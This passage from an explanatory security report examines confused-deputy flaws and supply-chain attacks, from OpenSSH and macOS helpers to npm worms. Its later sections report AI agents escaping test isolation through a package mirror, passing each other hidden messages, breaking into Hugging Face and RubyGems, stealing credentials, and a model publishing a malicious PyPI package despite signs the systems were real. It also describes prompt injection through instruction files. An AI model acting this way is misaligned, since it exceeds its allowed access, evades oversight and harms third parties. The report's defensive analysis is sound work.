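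After the split, about a third of the code kept its privilege (8,391 of 25,980 lines, counting the libraries OpenSSH used). In OpenSSH's own code, the share was about a quarter. The programmers changed about 950 existing lines and added about 3,000. Login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. Provos and colleagues reviewed five known security flaws and concluded that the split would have contained all of them. One was in a compression library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own source code could not have found it.

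As Provos and colleagues acknowledge, counting lines is a rough measure of safety because it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. The design has nevertheless lasted, and OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory. Privilege separation mainly protects against ordinary bugs in the unprivileged part. A monitor that granted a request it should refuse would still be a confused deputy, so the list of permitted requests has to be short enough to review.

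### Privileged helper tools on macOS

Similarly, an ordinary Mac app that sometimes needs administrator access can install a *privileged helper tool*, a background service that runs with full control of the system. The app sends requests to the helper through XPC, Apple's system for interprocess communication.

Researchers have reported many helpers that do not verify who is calling. Objective Development's *The Story Behind CVE-2019-13013* explains how this happened in Little Snitch, the company's network monitor. An app and its helper each contain a list of signing requirements for the other. macOS checks these requirements only when it installs or updates the helper, as the software engineer Vashchenko explains in conference slides, but the programmer believed that the helper's list controlled which apps could send it requests. Many documents on the internet contained the same mistake.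 Common sample code lacked this check too, and the security researcher theevilbit reproduces a standard version that accepts every connection.

As a result, any program on the computer could ask Little Snitch's helper to use its administrator access. Another of the company's programmers discovered this in an internal review, after looking for proof that macOS authorized connections and finding none. The company released a fix, but had to release a second update after realizing that updating the app left the old helper in place until the user next created a diagnostics report.

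Objective Development warns that when a user removes an app, its helper usually stays behind with nothing to update it. Removing an app can therefore be worse for security than updating it. An agent on such a machine could reach a helper whose app the owner deleted years ago.

*iService* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used automated analysis on four versions of macOS and found 11 confused deputies in Apple's own system services. Five were previously unknown, and Apple confirmed and fixed them.

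Apple's remedy lets a helper attach a code-signing requirement to each connection. A code signature identifies a program's developer and shows whether anyone has altered the program, so the helper can refuse callers that its own developer did not sign. An earlier reply on Apple's developer forum, in the thread *Can one restrict XPC communications to only occur between processes*, recommended a weaker check, looking up the caller's signature by its process number, which Objective Development calls inherently insecure. Pinto (2026), in *Trust No One*, reports that helpers in two major security products were still accepting callers they should have refused, and that both vendors have since added protections.

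A signature identifies the calling program but does not show whose request the program is passing on. If a user lets an agent operate an approved app, the signature is the same whether the request came from the user or the agent.

### A converter that followed references

ImageMagick is a free program that many websites have used to resize and convert the pictures people upload. In May 2016 its maintainers fixed a group of flaws that became known as ImageTragick. Two of them, CVE-2016-3717 and CVE-2016-3718, involved image formats that describe a picture with instructions, which can refer to other files or web addresses. ImageMagick followed those references while converting the picture.

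An image file could make the image converter read other files or contact network addresses. This was harmless when people converted their own pictures on their own computers. On a web server, however, a stranger supplied the picture and the converter ran with the server's access. A crafted image could make it read a file the stranger had no right to open, or contact an address of the stranger's choosing, including one inside the organization's network. Internal services often trust requests from nearby machines, so the stranger could also exploit the converter's position on the network.

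The best-known ImageTragick flaw was an ordinary bug, in which poor filtering of text let an image run commands. The two reference flaws are more like the one in Hardy's compiler, because the code was meant to follow references. The maintainers restricted the feature, and administrators could use ImageMagick's policy file to turn off the formats and references their site did not need. A sandbox containing only the input picture and a place for the output would give similar protection, even against a reference feature nobody had thought to turn off. The same reasoning applies when an agent passes a stranger's document to a converter, including one it reaches through MCP.

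### Where the comparison with agents breaks

A helper that checks nothing responds the same way to an agent as to a malicious app. These studies are good evidence that experienced companies ship helpers with missing checks, and that an agent on an ordinary computer may be able to reach some of them. They do not show how often agents would make a harmful request. The Android researchers wrote programs to exploit the flaws, whereas an agent might send the same request because injected text misled it or because it was trying to finish a task.

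Android gives each app a separate identity, so IPC Inspection could compare the permissions of two apps. But an agent on a computer usually runs under its user's account, so a helper that looks up its caller through the operating system gets only the user's name. To apply Felt and colleagues' rule, someone would first have to give the agent its own identity or attach the agent's limits to each request.

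Replies are a larger difference. IPC Inspection reduces the permissions of an app that receives a request, but not those of a requester that receives a reply. Felt and colleagues recognized that a malicious reply could lead a privileged requester to do something harmful. They judged this uncommon and did not defend against it, because reducing the requester's permissions after a reply would have broken normal apps. Beer Cloud, for example, could not have sent the user's location to its server after receiving a reply from a scanner with no location permission. With agents, a malicious reply is a standard route for indirect prompt injection. Reducing the agent's authority after every reply would close that route, but with the same drawback as the privilege-dropping rule that David C repeats.

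OpenSSH's programmers could list the monitor's valid requests in advance because every login follows the same few stages. A coding agent's next request, however, depends on its task and what it has just read. A package installer or build service could still accept only a short list of operations, but its programmers could not list in advance which packages or releases each task would need.

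## Incidents in which package installers ran hostile code

A package installer usually runs code that comes with the packages, even if it accepts only a short list of operations. Whoever requests the installation may never have heard of the people who wrote that code.

### What one install command does

npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript, and the public registry it downloads from has the same name. When a developer tells npm to install a library, it first resolves dependencies. This means working out which other packages the library needs, which packages those need in turn, and which version of each to use. It then downloads them all and runs any install scripts they contain. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, note that these scripts run automatically with the user's full privileges, before the developer's own program has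 used the library at all. A script can read the user's files, contact the network and read environment variables, where developers often keep passwords for other services.

The scripts have a legitimate use. *Typing one install command has run strangers' code on developer machines* (Rojas, 2026) traces them to npm's early days, when they did tasks such as compiling part of a package for the user's type of computer.

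Guo and colleagues cite earlier findings that only 2.2% of npm packages declare an install script, but that the average package implicitly trusts 79 packages from other people. If those 79 were typical of the registry, one or two of them would have an install script. A developer who chooses one package may therefore run code from a publisher several steps away in the dependency chain.

### Nx, August 2025

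Nx is a tool for building large JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published eight malicious versions of its main package, along with malicious versions of several companion packages. Those of the main package stayed on npm for about four hours.

OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces the maintainers' advisory, which traces the attack to an automated workflow that the team had added five days earlier. The workflow checked the titles of proposed code changes, which anyone could submit. A coding error let a title run commands, and a poor choice of settings gave the workflow write access to the project's repository. The attacker used that access to start the workflow that published releases and steal its npm token, a credential that lets a program publish without a person logging in. Someone had publicly warned about the error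 the day it appeared, and the team removed the workflow the next afternoon. But copies remained in older branches, and the team later reproduced the attack through one of them.

The malicious packages contained an install script that searched the user's files for credentials and uploaded the results to a public repository under the user's GitHub account. Strumpflohner reports in *S1ngularity* that the script also tried to get AI coding tools on the user's machine, such as Claude and Gemini, to help find files.

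Those AI tools were not confused deputies in the strict sense. The script already had the user's authority, so a tool with the same authority could not reach any file that the script couldn't. The attacker gained the use of a flexible search program already on the machine. An AI tool with additional access, such as a connection to a company's document store, could have given the script access it lacked.

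CyberInsider reports that the security firm Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 files in the leak. Wiz could count them because the script had made them public. In some cases, the script had run in automated builds.

Some victims had no project that used Nx. Nx Console, the Nx team's extension for the code editor VS Code, installed the newest version of Nx just to check the version number, so during those four hours, opening the editor was enough to run the hostile script. The team released a version of the extension without this check the next morning.

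### Shai-Hulud and its descendants

In September 2025 Shai-Hulud, a *worm* (a program that spreads copies of itself), began moving through npm. The security company Socket disclosed it on 15 September. The worm compromised more than 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. It searched each machine for GitHub tokens and for keys to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

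CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) describes a worm that spread by stealing credentials and publishing packages automatically. If a victim maintained packages, the stolen credentials could be enough to publish infected versions, which then reached the people who installed them. The affected packages included some from the security company CrowdStrike.

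Alan Karp's distinction between permission and authority helps explain how the worm spread so far. On any one machine, it had permission to open only what the user could open there, but its authority also included everything it could do elsewhere with the user's credentials, such as publishing new releases of software that thousands of other people would install.

Later attacks reused the name and the method. One hit PostHog, a maker of analytics software, in November 2025. heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* describes a campaign called "Mini Shai-Hulud", which Socket says has been active since 29 April 2026 on both npm and PyPI, the Python registry. It hit packages related to SAP, and then apparently 42 packages from TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites. The TanStack attack affected Grafana Labs, whose *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*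 (2026) reports that the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

On 1 June 2026 a related worm, Miasma, appeared in more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages. BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the attacker had taken over a maintainer's account and used it to run a counterfeit release workflow. Miasma used install scripts, and SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* found that it also planted launchers in projects' settings files for AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor.

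### LiteLLM and axios, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of it and of telnyx, another Python package. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, counts four malicious releases across the two packages and attributes them to stolen credentials.

On 31 March an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library for making web requests. They installed a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Rojas writes that the attacker stole a long-lived access token from the lead maintainer, whereas Santos-Grueiro writes that the attacker controlled the maintainer's whole npm account and had changed its email address. Maintainers can set a package to refuse uploads made with tokens, but that does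 not stop someone who has taken over the account. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents since 2018, including axios, and found that this setting would have blocked the 20 published with only a stolen token, but none of the other 21.

### The altered Claude Code extension, October 2026

On 29 October 2026 an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the extension marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

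Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company it used for training and running models. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy stored records of coding agents' sessions. A few of those records still contained credentials, which the attacker used to reach some of Cursor's internal tools and eventually to get a credential for the cache that delivered extensions to users. The attacker placed the altered copies directly in that cache. They never appeared in the public source from which the marketplace gets its extensions, or in Anthropic's own channels.

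In this incident, the hostile code was in the extension itself and needed no install script. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, it sent the attacker information about the computer and tried to set up lasting remote access. The attempt failed on most machines because turning on the remote-login service requires administrator rights, which the editor did not have.

Ordinary user permissions therefore limited the damage. They would have helped less on a computer with a privileged helper that accepts requests from any program, as Little Snitch's did before its fix. A Trojan horse in one product and a missing check in another can do more harm together than either would alone. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that the two were combined in this incident.

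### Trojan horses, and when the installer is a deputy

In most of these incidents, the developer made the request and the installer carried it out with the developer's own authority, so the hostile code was a Trojan horse. Such incidents don't meet the formal condition for a confused-deputy attack, because a developer $u$ is allowed to read their own stored credentials $r$, so $(u, r) \in R$.

The condition holds if $u$ is the package's publisher, who has no right to the developer's credentials. One could argue that the publisher is the real requester, because npm acts for both the developer who types the command and the publisher whose script it runs, just as Hardy's compiler acted for two parties. But the two cases differ in which program opens the files. In Hardy's story, the user named a file and the compiler opened it. The publisher of a malicious package supplies a program instead of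 naming a file, npm runs that program as designed, and the program opens the files.

An installer becomes a confused deputy when it has more authority than whoever chose the package. Suppose a company sandboxes its agents and gives them an installation service that runs as an administrator. When an agent names a package, the service runs the package's install script with administrator access. If the agent was not entitled to run code at that level, the service is a confused deputy, even if the package is harmless. If the package is malicious, its script is also a Trojan horse. None of the incident reports describes this arrangement on a victim's machine. The initial breach in the Nx attack came closer, because an automated workflow ran a stranger's text with the project's authority, but it also involved a coding error.

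An installation service that checks what its caller may do can refuse a sandboxed agent's request. That check would not have protected the Nx victims, who were entitled to install packages on their own computers. Running the installer with less authority, as Codex's sandbox does, helps in both cases.

### When an agent chooses the package

When an agent chooses which package to install, the name may come from the developer, the model's training or something the agent has just read. A stranger can therefore request a package by writing text that the agent will read. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes such an attempt, which the company Forever Security disclosed on 22 October 2026. An instruction file found in a Downloads folder was written to get Codex to install a malicious package.

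In an attack like this, the agent is a confused deputy, and the package it installs is a Trojan horse, as before. The attacker no longer needs to steal a maintainer's credentials or compromise a popular package, because any package will work if the attacker can get an agent to choose it.

Agents may also install packages more often than people do. In a contributed article, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) gives figures from Bloom Security, which studied agents at dozens of organizations. Agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and up to about 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Bloom sells security products, and its figures come from large companies, so they may not describe developers in general, but they do show that agents now install packages routinely.

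An agent that installs packages does not necessarily remove a safeguard, because few developers read install scripts either. Finding out whether agents check packages more or less carefully than people would take experiments, because incident reports rarely record who or what started an installation. The Nx advisory lists AI agents, editors and other scripts among the less obvious ways the malicious script might have run, but it does not estimate how often that happened. A package manager started by an agent usually runs under the developer's account, so ordinary system logs may look the same whether the agent or the developer started it.

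The reports also cover only what someone noticed. In the Nx case, a user raised the alarm about two hours after the first malicious release, and a team member saw the message almost an hour and a half later. If the attacker had not published the stolen files, the attack would have been harder to notice, and nobody could have counted the losses as Wiz did. Official databases also have gaps. Santos-Grueiro searched every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026 and found none for the PostHog attack, although PostHog had published a post-mortem. Counts of affected packages are a poor guide to harm, since one release of axios can reach far more computers than hundreds of obscure packages.

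### Scanning packages and blocking install scripts

A registry or a company can scan packages for malicious code before anyone installs them. Guo and colleagues compared 11 scanning tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 harmless packages. The best tool's F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, was about 96%, but some tools missed more than half of the malware. The main difficulty is that a script that compiles code and a script that steals passwords use many of the same operating system functions, so detection depends on inferring the script's purpose.

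Almost half of the packages in that comparison were malicious, but malicious packages make up a far smaller share of what people install. A scanner that wrongly flags a few harmless packages in every hundred would therefore produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use. Each false alarm either makes an agent's task fail or gives someone a reason to relax the rule.

npm 12, released in 2026, takes a simpler approach and blocks install scripts by default. GitHub, which runs npm, has called these scripts the largest way for code to run in the whole npm ecosystem. As Rojas explains, a developer who needs a package's script must now run a command that approves it, and npm records the approval. An earlier version of npm listed the scripts that the new rule would block, so that developers could prepare.

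Packages that need to compile something now fail until someone approves them, often with a confusing message about a missing module, and some maintainers have had to add instructions. The change also protects only the installation step. Hostile code in the library itself still runs when a program loads the library, and Rojas reports that attackers have already begun to shift to this method.

In February 2026, GitHub disclosed in *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* that a package fetched directly from a Git repository could run code during installation even when the user had turned install scripts off. It added a setting to block such packages and urged people to use it, but left it off at first so that existing projects would keep working.

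Approval is a weaker safeguard when an agent runs the installation. If the agent encounters a missing-module error and can approve scripts itself, the same program chooses the package and decides whether its scripts run. The rule helps only if approval must come from the developer or from a policy that the agent cannot change.

### Refusing releases with weaker evidence

Some npm releases come with *provenance*, a signed record of the automated workflow that built them. Stronger evidence shows that the workflow published the release through trusted publishing, which proves the workflow's identity to the registry without a stored token. An attacker who publishes with a stolen credential usually skips the workflow, so the malicious release may lack evidence that earlier releases had.

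In November 2025 pnpm, another package manager for JavaScript, added an optional rule based on this difference. In pnpm 10, let $e(v)$ be 2 if version $v$ came through trusted publishing, 1 if it has only provenance, and 0 if it has neither. pnpm refuses to install $v$ if

$$e(v) < \max_{w} e(w),$$

where $w$ ranges over the versions of the same package published before $v$. Test releases do not count against a stable one.

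Santos-Grueiro measured how often pnpm's rule blocks installation. Of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, 16 would not install at their latest version, nor would 76 in a sample of 997 recently updated packages. The rule usually blocked one of a package's dependencies rather than the package itself. Version 6.3.1 of semver, a library for comparing version numbers, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. Semver's maintainers had fixed a security flaw in the 7.x series and published the fix with provenance. In July 2023 a maintainer published the same fix for the older 6.x series by hand, without provenance, so pnpm's rule treats that release as a possible takeover.

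Santos-Grueiro also replayed the rule on the reconstructed attacks, and it flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. The results for the incidents described above show why it missed the others.

| Incident | Strongest evidence on earlier releases | Malicious releases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | provenance | 8 of 8 |
| @ctrl/tinycolor (Shai-Hulud), September 2025 | none | 0 of 2 |
| posthog-node, November 2025 | none | 0 of 3 |
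| LiteLLM and telnyx, March 2026 | none | 0 of 4 |
| axios, March 2026 | trusted publishing | 2 of 2 |

The rule can work only if a package had evidence to lose. In the wider search of npm advisories, 17.5% of attacked packages had such evidence, though a few large campaigns influence this figure so much that its 95% interval runs from 6.5% to 43.9%. The replay also assumes that attackers don't try to satisfy the rule, and Santos-Grueiro found that most of the flagged releases could have passed if the attackers had tried.

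Comparing a release only with earlier ones in the same series would block fewer legitimate releases, such as semver 6.3.1, but it would also admit one of the malicious axios releases. The attacker's version 0.30.4 followed the maintainers' 0.30.3 in an older series. Both came from the same account and neither had provenance, so the rule could not have distinguished them.

Waiting before installing new releases may work better. The 41 reconstructed malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and refusing anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of them. Since version 11, pnpm has waited a day by default. If no older release fits, it still accepts a newer one, unless the user has set the waiting period explicitly. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes. It depends on other people or scanners finding the problem during the delay, so it would protect less if nobody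 installed new releases early.

Developers who use the evidence rule often make exceptions to it. Of 4,516 public projects that had turned it on, 994 exempted semver 6.3.1, a narrow and reasonable exception. But 290 projects exempted whole packages, and exempting all of axios would also have let in the attacker's release. All 16 popular packages that failed are tools for building, checking or testing JavaScript, which a coding agent may well need. An agent that can edit a project's settings could add an exception to finish its task.

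### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing removes the need for a long-lived token like the one attackers stole from Nx. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* explains how it works. A package's maintainers register a repository and workflow with npm. When that workflow runs, it sends npm proof of its identity, and if the proof matches the registration, npm gives it a short-lived credential for publishing. This is a form of attenuation, since the workflow gets a narrow permission for one job instead of a token that works anywhere until someone revokes it.

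The day after the attack, the Nx team adopted trusted publishing and disabled publishing with tokens for its packages. It also began requiring a person to approve every release with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Approval takes maintainers some time, but it addresses a weakness of trusted publishing, which lets npm verify which workflow submitted a release but not whether the maintainers intended it.

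Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers. The Miasma releases of Red Hat's packages also had valid provenance, and npm accepted them as trusted. In these cases the registry was closer to a confused deputy than the installers were, because it used its authority to publish packages for someone who controlled the trusted workflow but had no right to publish them.

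In October 2026 Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in how npm identified repositories. According to Adebayo, npm trusted repositories by name rather than by permanent ID, and a name on GitHub can pass from one owner to another. Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads combined. An attacker would not have needed to steal credentials. Bloom also reported blocking a customer's AI agent as it tried to install one of the vulnerable packages. GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw.

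## Incidents involving build services, registries and package mirrors

Registries, build services and package mirrors serve everyone who sends them something, which can include strangers and agents, while a package manager on a laptop serves one developer. They process most submissions automatically, often by running code or fetching files that the submitter chose. They also have access that submitters lack, such as a software signing key or an internet connection.

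A privileged helper is dangerous when it has valuable access and accepts a wide range of input, as the services in the 2026 incidents did. A service that runs strangers' code in an empty, disconnected sandbox has no authority for that code to misuse. OpenSSH's monitor has plenty of authority, but it accepts only a few kinds of request.

### Secrets in automated workflows

On 31 March 2026, an automated workflow that OpenAI used in signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran one of the malicious axios releases published that day. A thief who obtained the signing certificate could have passed off malware as OpenAI's software. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI moves to contain a software supply-chain scare*, OpenAI treated the certificate as possibly compromised and required users of the affected apps to update them.

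The malicious release was a Trojan horse, but the workflow that ran it was not a confused deputy in the strict sense, because OpenAI had started the job. The workflow did, however, expose the certificate to code from outside the company. OpenAI could have limited the exposure by downloading packages in one job and signing the app in another. The signing job would still have signed whatever the first job produced, so a malicious package could have tampered with the app without access to the certificate.

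The Nx attacker needed a coding error to exploit a workflow with write access to the project. If a project runs an AI assistant in such a workflow, for example to sort incoming issues, an attacker can use an injected instruction to misuse whatever access the assistant has, without any coding error. An assistant that can only label issues can do little harm. Moving the publishing credential to a separate workflow is not enough if the assistant can start that workflow. The Nx attacker reached the npm token by starting the separate workflow that held it.

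### OpenAI's package mirror

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test environment reached the internet through the company's internal package mirror and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI used the mirror partly for safety. According to its technical report on the incident, each test ran in its own container, a kind of sandbox, and some tests needed to install packages. Containers would have needed internet access to contact public registries directly, so OpenAI had them request packages from its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial package repository made by JFrog. This reduced direct contact with the internet and made installation more reliable, but it also let agents with no internet connection send requests to a program that had one.

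Many workloads used the same credential for the mirror. METR, which evaluates AI systems, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate could therefore see traces of one another's installations and began leaving each other messages.

A shared credential is a configuration fault, even if the helper's code is perfect. The credential doesn't identify which agent is calling, so the helper can't apply different limits to different agents, and an administrator can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off the rest. OpenAI lists poor attribution of a model's network activity among the risks its network controls were supposed to address. Giving many workloads one credential made attribution harder.

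OpenAI had several warnings before it connected its agents to the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the messages and some forbidden internet access | No response described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test that was using the mirror | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
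| 5 July | After the mirror stopped working, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it and restricted its use |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity by accounts associated with the mirror | Stopped the tests and found the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

The 5 July alert followed an outage caused by the volume of agent activity. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions it knew about and limited the kinds of request agents could make. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access on 8 July. OpenAI reports that its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

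OpenAI names server-side request forgery as one class of flaw in the mirror. In this kind of flaw, a server fetches something from an address that the requester chose but could not reach. The mirror's job was to fetch files, and it used its own network access to do this for agents that were not entitled to the result, which made it a confused deputy. The mirror also had an ordinary bug. It failed to check a credential properly, which gave agents administrator rights.

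Removing the shared credential did not keep the agents off the internet, because they found another flaw in the rebuilt mirror. Restricting the mirror's network access would probably have done more. A mirror needs to contact only the registries it copies from, but this one could reach arbitrary addresses. A separate firewall that allowed connections only to those registries would have greatly reduced the exposure from a flaw in the mirror, but not eliminated it, because public registries accept uploads as well as downloads.

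OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from this research environment. Its new rules bar high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached-access service that some tasks need. Independent firewalls enforce the limits, and further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundaries. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that these workloads can reach.

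Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The agents were running without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, because the tests were meant to measure the models' full ability to find and exploit security flaws. In later preliminary experiments with the same kind of test, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to try to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and standing instructions of a production system. The report identifies that system as ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another. OpenAI reports only the ratio, not the underlying rates, and says that the tendency "can" drop this far.

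That result is about how often a model tries to misuse infrastructure. It doesn't make a mirror any safer when an agent does try.

### Hugging Face's dataset service

At Hugging Face, the agents got in through a service that automatically processes uploaded datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a dataset could run code on the company's servers through either a feature for loading datasets that come with their own code or a flaw in the handling of configuration files.

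OpenAI's report describes a third weakness, which closely resembles the ImageMagick reference flaws of 2016. A dataset could refer to files on the server processing it. The service opened those files using its own permissions and returned their contents, including credentials. This made it a confused deputy in almost the same way as Hardy's compiler.

Credentials from these servers helped the agents reach several of Hugging Face's internal clusters (groups of connected servers). If each server had been able to read only the dataset it was processing, a dangerous reference would have failed, and hostile code could have stolen little. Hugging Face closed the two code-execution paths, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the controls on what its clusters may run.

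### RubyGems and its documentation builder

In May 2026, agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the public registry for the programming language Ruby, and used some of them to run code on RubyDoc.info, a separate service that builds documentation for Ruby packages.

RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 packages. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported that the maintainers planned to tighten limits on account creation before reopening. The packages collected public meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of London councils, for reasons that were not publicly known at the time. Socket suggested that the campaign might be spam, a trial version of a worm, a data collector using the registry for storage, or a deliberate test of the registry's defences.

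Four months later, the AI researchers Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the campaign to OpenAI in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*. They noted that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names. Agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own had used a German wiki to exchange messages, and a later batch of the Ruby packages accessed 49 of the same files as those agents. The researchers worked only from the public packages and could not see the agents' reasoning.

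Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI then confirmed its agents had been involved and called the work benign. RubyGems says it cannot tell who wrote the packages. "Benign" may fairly describe a task such as looking up a council agenda, but Kitts and colleagues found that the agents also tried to steal users' RubyGems credentials through a then-unknown flaw. Willison (2026) notes in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that the maintainers patched this flaw more than two months later. It is not publicly known whether any of the attempts succeeded.

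The credential flaw was an ordinary bug in the registry, but RubyDoc's case is harder to classify because its builder worked as designed. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) explains that a package's documentation settings can refer to scripts, which the builder then runs. Through these scripts, the agents used the builder's processing time and network connection.

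The council pages were public, so RubyDoc gave the agents only what any visitor was allowed to see. But if OpenAI had barred the agents from fetching those pages themselves, RubyDoc was still a confused deputy, because it helped them get around a restriction it could not detect. The laptop helper that takes requests from an agent confined to one folder does the same. Kitts and colleagues say they do not know why the agents chose this route.

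Either way, narrower authority would have helped. A documentation builder needs only a package's source files and a place to write the finished pages. If it had had no network access while the package's scripts ran, it could not have fetched council agendas.

Registries have to interpret what publishers upload, which can introduce further bugs. In November 2026 RubyGems fixed a flaw that affected its upload server. ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026) reports that anyone with a package-publishing key could have triggered the flaw, and that the maintainers used it to run code in their own tests. They checked 29,100 packages from the previous month and found no sign of an attack, but they could not rule out earlier attacks because they had not kept logs for long enough.

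### A malicious package on PyPI

During a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's automated defences removed it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that an outside company, Irregular, built the exercise. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Claude therefore did not need to use a mirror or any other helper as a confused deputy to get online.

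A security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages from PyPI to check them for malware, installed the package, which then sent the scanner's credentials to Claude. Claude used them to get into the company's database. PyPI was not a confused deputy, because it lets the public register and publish packages.

The mistake was running this package with credentials that worked elsewhere. A malware scanner is supposed to run hostile code, but it could have done so in a sandbox with no useful credentials to steal. Anthropic believes the scanner treated PyPI packages as safe to install, which would explain the setup, but this is Anthropic's inference, not the security company's account.

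Anthropic has since changed its explanation of Claude's part. In July it considered the incident closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. In a longer analysis in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. Its researchers had rerun parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real. Claude acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

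If a mistaken belief had been the whole cause, closing the connection and correcting the instructions would have fixed the problem. But Anthropic now also describes the model as reckless, and has changed its testing of new models to look for this behavior. It has hardened its test environments and set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

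### How far the companies' accounts can be checked

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes otherwise.

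METR's review focused on 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the incidents in May, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and the reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published. The account of the early warnings, the description of the new controls and the 100-fold figure therefore come only from OpenAI. METR knew that a report might discourage companies from inviting outside reviewers in future. It says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

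A company's first account of incidents can be incomplete even after an extensive search. Anthropic initially searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The victims might not have revealed the incidents themselves. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the three organizations in the July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

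Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that for weeks OpenAI did not disclose its agents' use of the wiki. According to Kitts and colleagues, OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its agents' involvement before their report appeared. If so, Willison argues, OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own records or found it and chose not to tell the registry. Outsiders could investigate only because the agents had left thousands of packages in public. Incidents on a private mirror or build service leave no such trail, so they are likely to become known only if the owner detects and discloses them.

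Anthropic has agreed to a broader outside review than the one at OpenAI. METR will have at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees.

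## Audits of agent frameworks and coding tools

Outsiders can audit public code without waiting for an incident or for a company's permission. They read or test the software to look for missing checks. A careful auditor names a pinned version, which is one exact saved state of the code, so that others can repeat the work after the code changes. An audit can establish that a check is missing from that version, but not how many products depend on the code as shipped or how often anyone exploits the gap.

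### Three frameworks for building agents

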